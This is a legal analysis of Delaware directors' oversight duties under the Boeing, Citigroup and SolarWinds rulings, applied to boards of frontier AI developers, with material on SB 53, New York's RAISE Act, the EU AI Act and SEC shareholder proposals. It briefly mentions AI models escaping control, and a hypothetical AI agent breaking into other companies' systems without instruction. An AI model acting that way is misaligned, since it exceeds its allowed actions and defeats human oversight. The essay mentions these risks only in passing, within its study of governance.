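On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX flying out of Portland, Oregon. The aircraft landed safely with eight people slightly hurt. Boeing workers had taken out the plug's four retaining bolts to reach defective rivets, and nobody put the bolts back, recorded their removal or inspected the work. Shareholders brought another oversight suit, this time against 25 current and former directors and officers. The same judge dismissed it on August 13, 2026, in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026).

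Although nobody seriously disputed that Boeing had built the aircraft badly, its board now discussed airplane safety at every meeting. The Aerospace Safety Committee, whose independent members had relevant expertise, met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It received regular reports on manufacturing risks, repairs to defective work and safety concerns that employees had raised. Reports of incidents involving Boeing aircraft in service were meant to reach the directors within 24 hours where practicable. The audit committee received a yearly report on the main compliance risks. When the door plug blew off, the safety committee met within a day, whereas the board had taken weeks to hold a call after the Lion Air crash. The committee met twice more in the following week, and some of its members planned to join a factory inspection, which took place on January 18.

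The shareholders could hardly deny that this was a system, so they argued that the reports themselves were the red flags, and filled 95 pages of their complaint with examples. Boeing's lawyers argued that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." Zurn likewise objected that the shareholders' argument would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty.

Under the ruling, a warning counts only if it shows the directors that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm, and only if that harm resembles what later happened. Reports of inexperienced workers and defective parts from a supplier described ordinary business risks. Reports of debris left inside aircraft and poor tool control concerned compliance, but the shareholders did not connect them to the missing bolts.

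Some of the evidence came closer to showing bad faith. Boeing employees had to stamp each manufacturing step to certify that they had completed it correctly, and some stamped steps wrongly. The directors learned from the 2023 compliance report that the problem had stayed steady since 2021 and that management's efforts had not yet brought "meaningful improvement". Zurn still found no bad faith, because management had studied the causes, added training and kept the directors informed. Directors who monitor management's efforts to fix a problem can therefore satisfy the duty even if those efforts fail for two years.

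The treatment of removal records is more troubling, since an unrecorded removal led to the blowout. The directors knew that the FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action. But the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what these were about, so the letters and notices did not count as red flags. The vaguer the reports to a board are, the harder it is to argue later that the directors saw a warning. Directors who kept those reports vague on purpose would be acting in bad faith, but a plaintiff would struggle to prove intent.

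The shareholders also challenged the board's production targets, which they said Boeing could not meet safely or lawfully. They relied on *Massey Energy* (2011), in which the leaders of a coal company had allegedly chosen to break mine-safety law for profit. Nothing in the complaint suggested that Boeing's targets were illegal, and Boeing had sometimes delayed production increases because of defects or regulators' orders. Zurn treated the targets as business decisions. A court would probably treat an AI developer's board the same way if it approved an ambitious launch date, unless the board knew that the company could meet the date only by breaking the law.

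Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changed the law. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* treats it as reducing directors' exposure, while Wachtell Lipton (2026) presents it as reaffirming that the law requires a good-faith effort, not infallibility. The second reading fits the cases better. The same judge reached opposite results in two cases about Boeing, and the two boards had behaved very differently. The rule that a warning must resemble the eventual harm also predates this case, though Zurn applied it strictly.

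### Why the minutes matter

In all three cases the shareholders built their complaints largely from the company's own documents. Section 220 of the Delaware Code lets shareholders inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, which includes investigating possible wrongdoing if they have some credible basis for suspecting it. They make the request before they sue, when they cannot yet obtain documents through discovery.

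If a company hands over its board records and they contain no discussion of safety, a court may infer that no discussion took place. A director who remembers a conversation about listeria cannot rely on it at this stage if nobody wrote it down. In the door plug case the records helped the defence, because Zurn could read them alongside the complaint and see what the directors had received and how management had responded. After the earlier ruling, Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) had advised boards to document their safety work in a form they could produce under section 220.

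Delaware narrowed the section in March 2025. Shareholders can now normally obtain only documents on a fixed list, including the charter, the bylaws, board and committee minutes, and materials that directors received in connection with actions they took. The request must describe its purpose and the records sought with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. If the company kept no minutes, the court may order it to produce their functional equivalent. A shareholder who wants anything else, such as executives' emails, must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary.

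At an AI developer, access to records could decide whether shareholders can bring a claim. Suppose the safety team writes to the chief executive that it had to cut its tests short, and the chief executive tells the directors that the tests went well. The minutes would record what the chief executive said, and shareholders would probably never see the safety team's message. They might not get the slides from a safety briefing either, if the directors took no action on it. For anything else, they would have to rely on a whistleblower, a regulator or the press.

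The change helps much less when a board never discusses safety, because its minutes are still on the list and would show the omission. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) observes that plaintiffs still use the method.

### What an AI developer's board would have to do

If courts treated the safety of frontier models as mission-critical, a developer's directors would need a regular way to learn about it, either through a committee or as a full board. Directors and officers would also have to respond in good faith to any red flag that reached them.

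The duty to monitor safety does not require a developer's board to approve models. The board could read a good safety report every quarter, ask hard questions about it and leave every release to the chief executive. Nobody suggested that Blue Bell's directors should have approved each batch of ice cream, and the 2026 ruling did not depend on whether Boeing's safety committee could halt a delivery.

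The cases also give no one a veto over a release. Shareholders sue only after the company has suffered harm. A head of safety whose warning reaches the board has done what the duty requires, but cannot stop the launch if the directors decide to proceed. The directors can stop it, but that power comes from their general authority over the business, which predates *Caremark*. After a red flag, they may choose any response they honestly believe is adequate, including a launch with extra safeguards. The cases come closest to requiring a particular outcome through the principle behind *Massey*, that directors may not knowingly let the company break the law. If they learned that a release would be illegal, they would have to prevent it.

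Law firms recommend more than the courts have required. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to assign responsibility for each mission-critical risk, set up ways to escalate problems and keep records as they go. Morrison & Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!*, which covers AI at companies generally, suggests defining in advance which events must be reported to the board, by whom and how soon. Its examples include major model failures and high-risk deployments. It also suggests including planned rollouts in the regular reports.

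Notice of planned releases would matter a great deal at an AI developer. The directors in these cases did not breach their duties merely by not hearing about a product before its launch. But a board that learns about models only from quarterly reports may not hear about the latest one until customers have been using it for two months. Advance notice would at least give the board time to use the power it already has.

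### How far the analogy goes

A developer that sells little except access to its models looks a lot like Blue Bell. It has essentially one product, a serious failure could kill people, and customers who stopped trusting the product would leave. Bafus, Bell and Grasso say in *AI in the Boardroom* that directors must set up and monitor AI governance systems, particularly where AI is a mission-critical risk, and few companies seem to fit that description better. AI is only one of several businesses at Alphabet or Meta, but that might not make much difference, because the Court of Chancery has also allowed an oversight claim to proceed over a single subsidiary of a large drug distributor.

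A bigger problem for the analogy is that food and aircraft makers operate under detailed safety rules, and both Blue Bell and Boeing's first case involved compliance with them. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, considers when a risk could count as mission-critical without such rules. It concludes that this might take an "extreme hypothetical", a phrase from an earlier Delaware decision, and that AI could plausibly present one.

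The duty to have a reporting system probably still applies despite this difficulty, since Strine relied on customers' safety as well as on FDA rules. A claim that directors ignored red flags is harder to sustain. If tests show that a model could help someone make a weapon, but no law forbids its release, the result is not a sign that the company is breaking the law. The plaintiffs would have to argue that it showed the company was heading for disaster, and the directors would reply that they had weighed a business risk. Recent AI statutes fill part of this gap.

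Delaware's standard for Boeing's directors is mild, but the FAA can also stop the company's aircraft from flying. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft within hours of the door plug blowout and later capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month. No American statute requires a developer to get a certificate like the FAA's before it releases a frontier model, so much more depends on what the developer's own directors choose to do.

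The evidence is also less conclusive for AI models. A swab from a factory floor either contains listeria or does not, but testers may disagree about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and a weak test can miss an ability the model has. A court would see many bad results as what Zurn called yellow flags, especially if management was already working on them.

*Clovis Oncology* (2019) suggests a limit to that defence. The company was testing a promising cancer drug under a protocol that counted only confirmed responses to treatment, but its management reported a higher response rate that included unconfirmed ones. The directors allegedly saw reports that revealed this and did nothing, and the Court of Chancery let the claim against them proceed. An AI developer's directors would be in a similar position if they ignored board papers showing that staff had replaced a test in the safety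 framework with an easier one, though drug regulation backed Clovis's protocol and a safety framework may be only the company's own promise.

Timing may be the hardest difference to overcome. Blue Bell's managers received warnings well before the board faced a crisis, and Boeing's directors had more than four months between the crashes. The oversight duty works best when a warning arrives, the board has time to respond, and a court can later see whether it did. With a new AI model, a company might get one ambiguous test result a week before launch and have no earlier accident to learn from. Courts look for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, and a single bad decision to release would rarely amount to one, however much harm it caused.

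## Citigroup and SolarWinds: risks the board may leave to management

Blue Bell and Boeing had to follow food and aviation rules, so their shareholders could argue that the directors had not checked whether the companies complied. In many corporate disasters, the company breaks no law. A bank may buy assets that lose their value, or hackers may break into a software company. Delaware judges call such dangers business risk, and they have been much more reluctant to hold directors liable for overlooking them than for overlooking violations of positive law, meaning binding rules such as statutes and regulations. The distinction matters to AI developers because, until 2026, hardly any binding American rule covered the safety of a frontier model.

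### Citigroup's mortgage losses

In 2007 Citigroup had about $55 billion of exposure to subprime mortgages, home loans to borrowers with weak credit. The bank had packaged some of this debt into securities and promised some buyers that it would take them back at the original price. House prices fell and borrowers defaulted. In January 2008 Citigroup announced an $18.1 billion write-down and a quarterly loss of $9.83 billion. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to monitor the danger. The judge who had tried the Disney case dismissed the oversight claim before trial in *In Re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (Chandler, 2009).

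Nearly all the warnings cited in the complaint were public. In May 2005 the economist Paul Krugman wrote in the New York Times that the housing market showed signs of a speculative bubble. A year later Ameriquest, a leading subprime lender, closed all 229 of its retail offices. Other lenders filed for bankruptcy in 2007, and that July the rating agencies downgraded bonds that depended on subprime mortgages. The shareholders thought Citigroup's directors had special reason to notice these warnings, because most of them sat on the audit and risk committee, whose members counted as financial experts. Nine had also been on the board when Citigroup helped finance transactions that let the energy company Enron hide its true condition, which cost the bank about $120 million.

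None of this persuaded Chandler. The warnings concerned a worsening market, not misconduct inside Citigroup. The shareholders accepted that the bank had procedures for monitoring risk, and the audit and risk committee had met 23 times in two years. The directors' expertise did not raise the standard they had to meet, and neither did the Enron affair, because it had no real connection with mortgages.

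Chandler's larger objection was that banks make money by taking risks. After a huge loss, a court can hardly tell whether the directors misjudged the odds or judged them correctly and were unlucky. The duty of oversight is meant to make directors discover and stop wrongdoing. If judges used it to decide how much risk a bank should have taken, they would be second-guessing decisions that the business judgment rule protects. One claim did survive, but it challenged the board's own decision to approve a retirement package for the departing chief executive, Charles Prince.

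Chandler accepted that some set of facts might support a claim that directors failed to oversee business risk. Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Citigroup* (2009), a law firm's commentary, concluded that a duty to oversee such risk now existed in theory, but that plaintiffs would find it even harder to enforce than an ordinary Caremark claim. Later judges have been less sure that this duty exists.

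A developer that releases a model accepts some danger in exchange for a return, much as a bank does when it invests. But Citigroup's shareholders had chosen to invest in a business that took financial risks, while people who die in an attack planned with an AI model never agreed to the risk. That difference would do little to help a plaintiff in Delaware, who would still have to show bad faith towards the company.

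### SolarWinds and the password

SolarWinds sold software that companies and government agencies used to manage their computer systems. Its main product, Orion, needed access to those systems. According to the shareholders' complaint, Russian hackers got into the environment where SolarWinds built Orion, perhaps as early as January 2019, and hid malicious code in its updates. Customers let the hackers in when they installed the updates. The attack became public in December 2020. It affected up to 18,000 customers, including the Pentagon, and SolarWinds' shares lost almost 40% of their value.

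SolarWinds listed its shares in October 2018, and for the next 26 months the full board allegedly did not discuss cybersecurity. Two of its committees were responsible for the subject. One of them, the nominating and governance committee, heard a single briefing from management in February 2019 and tentatively scheduled a second discussion that never took place.

The shareholders also relied on warnings received lower down in the company. In 2017 its cybersecurity strategist told technology and marketing executives about security failings, and later resigned, complaining that they had not made the requested changes. In November 2019 an outsider emailed technical staff to point out that the company was using the password "solarwinds123".

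In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022), Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit. He found that the 2019 briefing was not a red flag, because it gave no sign of an imminent disaster, and that holding it was itself an act of oversight. Directors cannot ignore a warning in bad faith if it never reaches them, and nobody had alleged that they knew about the strategist's resignation email, which had gone to the chief marketing officer before the company was listed. Nor had they heard about the password, which Glasscock called "farcical".

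The shareholders' stronger argument was that hearing nothing for 26 months proved the board had no working reporting system. Glasscock disagreed because the committees were real, and committee members may use their own judgment about what to bring to the full board. A prudent director would have worried about the silence, but failing to ask about it was carelessness, which the exculpation clause in SolarWinds' charter covered.

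Judged only by how much attention it paid to the risk, SolarWinds' board looks closer to Blue Bell's than to the Boeing board that won in 2026. A single briefing to one committee was just enough to distinguish SolarWinds from a company with no oversight system. The cases also differed because Blue Bell had to follow food-safety rules, and Glasscock thought a missing system was weaker evidence of bad faith when the risk lay outside positive law.

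### Was cybersecurity mission-critical?

Glasscock wrote that cybersecurity "is mission critical" for online service providers, but he declined to decide what followed from that. He doubted whether the oversight duty covered business risk at all. No Delaware court had imposed liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though he could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which directors' bad faith would lead to liability. Writers at the Safra Center later applied that phrase to AI.

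He was also unsure that a crime by outsiders was connected closely enough to anything the board did. A 2021 ruling had raised the same difficulty after hackers breached the systems of the hotel company Marriott. The judge in that case stressed the growing importance of cybersecurity but dismissed the claim, partly because Marriott was the victim of an illegal act and had not committed one.

The shareholders cited two documents on cybersecurity as the missing law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had issued guidance in 2018, and the New York Stock Exchange had published a guide for directors and officers. Glasscock held that neither was positive law on how to manage the risk. The SEC's guidance covered what companies disclose to investors, and the shareholders had not alleged that the exchange's guide was binding.

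SC Media reported that the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal on May 17, 2023, for the reasons Glasscock had given, so it also left open the questions he had not resolved.

If a criminal used an AI model to plan an attack, the developer's directors would cite SolarWinds, though the comparison is imperfect. SolarWinds did not know its updates carried malicious code, whereas a developer may release a model after its own tests suggest it could help an attacker. And if an AI agent broke into other companies' systems without anyone telling it to, there would be no outside criminal to blame. A court could distinguish SolarWinds on either ground, but it would still be applying the oversight duty to a risk that no law required the company to control.

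### When a safety framework becomes law

Legislators can remove that obstacle by attaching a legal duty to the risk. California did so with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

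SB 53 also requires the developer to "comply with" its framework. This requirement matters most for corporate law because it makes a breach of the framework a breach of state law. Before SB 53, a safety framework resembled the committee charter in Citigroup, an internal document whose aspirations did not set the standard for directors' liability.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) imposes the same duty. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026 that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The European Union's AI Act instead requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", regardless of their own policies.

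| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | In force since January 1, 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2026 |
| Central duty | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Publish a detailed safety framework and comply with it | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep models secure |
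| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report without undue delay |
| Largest main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
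| Role for directors or officers | Receive employees' safety reports every quarter | None, but the company must name three contacts | None for these models, but the Code of Practice assigns responsibilities |

None of these laws requires a board to approve a release. SB 53 comes closest to involving directors, through its whistleblower protections. A large developer must let employees who work on serious safety risks report dangers or violations anonymously. At least once a quarter, it must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

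This procedural rule matters because in Delaware a claim often depends on what directors knew. The SolarWinds strategist's complaint went no higher than the chief marketing officer. A similar complaint made through California's channel would have to reach the board, so the directors could not say that nobody had told them. It might arrive too late, though. If an employee reported a skipped test in the first week of a quarter, the company could launch the model before sharing the report with the board and still meet the quarterly deadline.

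The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no equivalent rule. It forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement listing its main owners and three people who can answer officials' questions. This resembles a licence, but the regulator collects the statement and does not judge whether the model is safe. More duties may follow. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act.

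The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the fullest allocation of responsibility. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, a company can assign oversight of systemic risk to a board committee, such as a risk committee, or to another suitable independent body. Executives in charge of research or products manage the risks from their own work. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them and must not also run the business activities that create the risk. Signatories also promise to release a model only if they themselves have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

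A Delaware court would probably count the AI Act as positive law for a company bound by the Act, because the usual definition of bad faith refers to "applicable positive law" without limiting this to American law. The code is harder to classify because a developer may ignore it and comply with the AI Act in another way, so breaking the code does not necessarily break the law.

The American statutes may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. If Congress or a court displaced the state laws, a safety framework would again be only a promise by the company.

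### The same disaster under two sets of facts

Suppose a developer's framework sets two conditions for releasing any model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The developer must screen out dangerous requests, and outside experts must spend two weeks before release trying to defeat the screening. The developer releases such a model. A small group gets past the screening, makes a toxin and kills 60 people. Customers leave, victims sue, and shareholders bring a derivative suit against the directors.

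In the first scenario, the company followed its framework. The experts found no way through in their two weeks, a committee of directors received a summary, and the chief executive approved the launch. The framework turned out to be inadequate, but SB 53 does not set a minimum standard for testing or forbid the release of a dangerous model, so the shareholders are left with a claim about business risk. They might find a board paper in which one expert called two weeks too short. The directors would reply that they had considered this and relied on the overall result, and a court following Citigroup would almost certainly dismiss the claim. The shareholders would need something like Glasscock's extreme hypothetical, such as directors who expected a catastrophe that would ruin the company but still allowed the launch.

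If staff cancelled the experts' work to meet the launch date, the company has failed to comply with its own framework, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. That failure alone does not make the directors liable. Shareholders must still show that the directors acted in bad faith, which depends largely on what the board knew.

If a board paper had told the directors that the test would not take place, and they let the launch proceed, the claim would probably survive a motion to dismiss. The shareholders could argue that the directors knowingly let the company break the law, as in the *Massey* coal-mining case, and neither the launch's profits nor an exculpation clause would protect them. The directors could owe the company much more than $1 million, because the shareholders would seek its losses from the whole disaster. Their best remaining argument would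 be that skipping the test did not cause those losses, because the experts would have found nothing in two weeks.

If nobody told the directors, they are in the same position as SolarWinds' directors, whom nobody told about the password. The shareholders could not say that the board ignored a warning, so they would have to argue that it had no real reporting system, which is the other ground for a Caremark claim. SB 53 helps them because it makes compliance with the framework a legal duty at the centre of the developer's business, much as food safety was at Blue Bell. A board with no means of checking compliance would be vulnerable to that claim. A board that received regular compliance reports, but was deceived by management, would probably be safe from liability, though the executives who deceived it would not.

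The shareholders could bring either claim even though only the attorney general can collect California's penalties and the RAISE Act creates no private right to sue. They would be suing to enforce the directors' duties under Delaware law, using the violation of the statute as evidence. Both acts state that they do not limit rights or remedies under existing law.

The directors had a lawful way to skip the test. SB 53 lets a developer amend its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company could apparently delete the test, launch a few days later and publish its justification after the launch. It would then have to defend the change in public, which might deter some boards. The law also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, since a promise to do "appropriate" testing is hard to break. New York's requirement that the framework describe these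 matters in detail may limit that.

Frameworks can also cover who approves a release. Both state laws require them to describe how the company reviews risks when deciding to deploy a model, as well as its internal governance practices. OpenAI's framework documents, for example, give roles to an internal advisory group and a committee of the board. If a framework requires a particular committee to approve a dangerous model, launching the model without that approval would violate state law as well as company policy. Neither law creates such a veto itself, and a company that adopts one is legally bound by it only until it amends the framework.

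### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name his administration prefers for AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the six American companies that signed it as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The accord contained four voluntary commitments and no dates. On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

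By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment involving directors is the most loosely worded, since each company will only "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee by that date to review compliance. Stan points out that the auditors' work has no deadline, so a company could hire an auditor in December and wait indefinitely for the results.

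These promises almost certainly do not count as positive law. In SolarWinds, even guidance from the federal regulator of listed companies did not qualify, and the accord is weaker than that guidance because a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the framework binding. Until that happens, a director who knowingly let a company miss the December deadlines would break a promise to the president but would not cause the company to break the law.

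The accord could still affect a lawsuit indirectly. An outside auditor might tell the board committee that the company was violating its published framework, which would give the directors a clear red flag, recorded in the minutes. A company might also copy the accord's standards into its framework, and SB 53 would then require it to follow them. SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A developer that had signed the accord and done nothing would therefore take a greater legal risk by announcing that its controls were in place than by saying nothing.

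In November 2026, Claims Journal reported that Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's laws against unfair business practices. The nonprofits asked the court to halt further development of the most advanced models, whatever the companies' boards decide.

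## Walmart, Apple and BJ's: whether shareholders may vote on products and AI

Shareholders of a company listed in the United States can ask their fellow shareholders to vote on how the company handles its products, rather than waiting to sue the directors after a disaster. Few shareholders attend annual meetings, so most vote by proxy, using a card that the company sends with a proxy statement describing the items on the ballot. SEC Rule 14a-8 requires the company to include a qualifying shareholder's proposal in these materials, which saves the shareholder the cost of contacting thousands of other investors. Someone who has held at least $2,000 of stock for at least three years can submit one proposal of up to 500 words for each meeting.

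A company can exclude a shareholder proposal on any of thirteen grounds. For proposals about AI, companies typically rely on the ordinary business exclusion, as Rinkerman notes in *AI Proxy Wars*.

### What counts as ordinary business

Rule 14a-8(i)(7) does not define "ordinary business". *Trinity Wall Street v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.* (2015), a ruling by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, traces how the SEC has interpreted the term since 1976. That year the SEC considered letting a company exclude a proposal if its board would not need to act on the matter. It dropped the idea because boards delegate different amounts of work to management, so the result would vary from company to company. Whether an AI developer's board votes on releases therefore does not determine whether shareholders may vote on them.

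The SEC also said in 1976 that its staff had been wrong to let utilities exclude proposals against building nuclear power plants. A utility builds power plants as part of its business, but the economic and safety implications of a nuclear plant put the decision to build one beyond ordinary business.

In 1983 the SEC changed how its staff decide whether a company may exclude a shareholder proposal that requests a report or review. Since then, the staff have looked at the subject of the requested report or review. They had earlier let the food company Castle & Cooke exclude a proposal to change its production methods in poor countries, but later refused to let it exclude a request for a committee to review its farming there. The SEC thought the two proposals deserved the same treatment.

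The current test dates from 1998 and has two parts. The first concerns the proposal's subject matter. Some tasks, such as hiring, choosing suppliers and setting production levels, are so basic to running a company that shareholders cannot practically supervise them. A proposal about such a task can still go on the ballot if it focuses on a social policy issue significant enough to "transcend" day-to-day business. The second part, on micromanagement, lets a company exclude even a proposal on an important issue if the proposal goes into intricate detail or imposes particular deadlines or methods for carrying out a complex policy.

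### Trinity and Walmart's guns

After the Sandy Hook school shooting in December 2012, Trinity Wall Street, an Episcopal parish in New York that owned Walmart stock, objected to the company's gun sales. About a third of Walmart's 3,000 stores sold guns that could take more than ten rounds, but the company would not sell music with a parental advisory label. Trinity concluded that Walmart had no consistent policy on harmful products.

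Trinity proposed that a committee of Walmart's board oversee the standards for deciding whether to sell products that especially endangered public safety, could seriously damage the company's reputation, or would strike many people as offensive to the family and community values behind its brand. In the proposal, Trinity did not ask Walmart to stop selling guns or any other product.

In March 2014, the SEC's staff gave Walmart a no-action letter, meaning that they would not recommend enforcement action if the company left Trinity's proposal out of its proxy materials. Such letters are informal and do not bind courts. Trinity sued on April 1, 17 days before the materials were due at the printer. The trial court did not stop Walmart from omitting the proposal that year, but ruled in Trinity's favour in November, mainly because the proposal was a request to the board and left the choice of products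 to the company.

The Third Circuit reversed that decision. Judge Thomas Ambro, writing for the majority, held that a proposal's subject is its ultimate consequence. If "improved corporate governance" could be the subject, shareholders could avoid the exclusion by asking for board oversight. The likely consequence here was a change in what Walmart sold, and choosing products is the core of a retailer's business. The proposal left that choice to Walmart, but a proposal need only relate to ordinary business to be excludable.

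Ambro accepted that Trinity had raised a significant policy issue, but held that the issue must also meet a separate requirement of transcending the company's business. He took this to mean that the issue must be "divorced from" the details of how the company approaches its core business. On this view, a supermarket could exclude a proposal asking it to evaluate its sale of sugary drinks over concerns about childhood obesity, but not one about discriminatory hiring, because hiring, though important, is not the core business of a supermarket.

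Ambro distinguished Walmart from manufacturers with a narrow range of products. SEC staff had refused to let Philip Morris exclude a proposal to leave the tobacco business, or to let the gunmaker Sturm, Ruger exclude a request for a report on its policies for reducing gun violence. Ambro reasoned that such companies do not consider every day whether to keep selling their core product, so a proposal to stop selling it concerns the company's existence, whereas Walmart chooses among thousands of products all the time.

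Judge Patty Shwartz agreed that Walmart could exclude the proposal, but thought the majority's test might keep shareholders from voting on many matters they should have a say in. She read the SEC's 1998 guidance to mean that a proposal focused on a sufficiently significant social issue transcends ordinary business for that reason, even if it deals directly with production or suppliers. She thought Trinity's proposal failed because it lacked this focus, since it mentioned guns but could have covered thousands of other products. She and the third judge, Thomas Vanaskie, also found it too vague, because nobody could say what "many" people would find offensive to family values.

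The SEC's staff sided with Shwartz in guidance issued that October. The nuclear plant example supports their view, because the SEC thought shareholders should be able to vote on building power plants even though that is at the core of a utility's business.

### How the test would apply to a model release

An AI developer's shareholders might ask its board, in wording close to Trinity's, to oversee the standards for releasing models that could endanger the public. Under the majority's test, it would not help that the request is modest or that it concerns the board. The result would depend largely on what the company sells. A developer that sells little except access to its own models looks like the tobacco company or the gunmaker, while a cloud business that offers dozens of models from different developers looks more like Walmart.

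Even the specialist developer could argue that a proposal about its next model would not concern its existence, unlike a proposal that it leave the frontier-model business altogether. Several times a year, its managers decide which model to launch, when and with what safeguards. They weigh cost, competition and customers' needs, much as Walmart's managers do when they choose products.

The shareholders would fare better under Shwartz's approach. The danger that a model could help someone kill large numbers of people seems at least as significant as the risks of a nuclear plant, and a proposal confined to that danger would have the focus that Trinity's lacked. Using the word "dangerous" without defining it would be risky, since it might cover anything from biological weapons to bad medical advice. The shareholders could avoid this problem by using the definition of catastrophic risk in California's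 SB 53 or a threshold in the company's own safety framework.

Micromanagement is a greater obstacle for proposals to control a particular launch. A demand that the company delay a named model until outside experts had tested it for 90 days would specify a method and a deadline. It would probably also come too late, because shareholders must normally submit proposals at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement, and the vote follows some weeks after the new statement goes out. The model might have been on sale for months by then. Shareholders can therefore influence company policy on future releases much more easily than they can stop the next one.

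### The Apple and Disney letters

The first disputed AI proposals asked companies to disclose information. In 2023 funds linked to the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, asked Apple for a "transparency report" on its use of AI in its operations and for any ethical guidelines it had adopted. They sent Disney almost the same proposal, which also asked about the board's role in overseeing AI. Both proposals allowed the company to leave out confidential information. Rinkerman thinks this exception greatly reduced the report's potential usefulness, because companies tend to treat the details of their AI systems as trade secrets.

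In support of the Apple proposal, the funds argued that AI could discriminate against employees, cause mass layoffs, violate people's privacy and mislead voters with fake media. Apple and Disney asked the SEC's staff to let them exclude the proposals. According to Tonkovic, they argued that their choice of technologies, ethical guidelines and workforce management were all ordinary business. Apple added that the request was too broad to address a significant social issue, and Disney said that AI was merely the latest development in workplace technology. Both also argued that the proposals would micromanage them, because the reports would involve details that shareholders could not assess.

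On January 3, 2024, the staff refused both requests. They concluded that the proposals transcended ordinary business and did not seek to micromanage the companies. The letters gave little reasoning, so they are weak evidence of what a court would decide. The proposals also differed considerably from a vote on releasing a model, because they were requests for information about how the companies used AI in their own operations, not requests to change anything.

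Apple's shareholders rejected the proposal the following month, but it won 37.5% of the votes cast. A similar request at Netflix won about 43% that June. A proposal at Microsoft dealt more directly with harm to the public. It called for an annual board report on the risks of the company's role in spreading AI-generated misinformation, and on how well the company's efforts to reduce the harm were working. It won 21% in December 2023, as Ervine reports in *SEC Staff Unable to Concur with No Action Requests* (2024).

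These are substantial minorities for proposals that the boards opposed, and directors who face re-election every year have reason to notice them. But all three proposals were non-binding, so the boards could lawfully have ignored even a majority vote. The results are also weak evidence of what shareholders think of limits on releases. An investor might vote for a report on AI risks because it costs the company almost nothing, and still oppose delaying a profitable model.

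### The 2025 guidance

SEC staff have changed their reading of the exclusion repeatedly, often after a change of administration. Their 2021 guidance focused on whether an issue had a broad effect on society. Staff Legal Bulletin 14M, issued on February 12, 2025, replaced that guidance and required the issue to be significant to the particular company. This might hurt a proposal about AI at a restaurant chain, but it should not hurt a safety proposal at an AI developer. Shareholders there could prove that safety is significant to the company by citing its own safety framework and its risk warnings to investors.

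The bulletin's stricter approach to micromanagement matters more. Staff could now let a company exclude a proposal that sought "a specific method, strategy, timeline, action, or outcome" in place of the judgment of management and the board. Sanford Lewis and Khadija Foda of the Shareholder Rights Group, which represents investors who file proposals, reviewed the 2025 decisions in *Beyond the Pendulum* and found that micromanagement had become the main barrier to proposals. Staff let Tesla exclude a request for a moratorium on minerals from deep-sea mining, and let Ford exclude one for a policy of not interfering with workers' right to organize.

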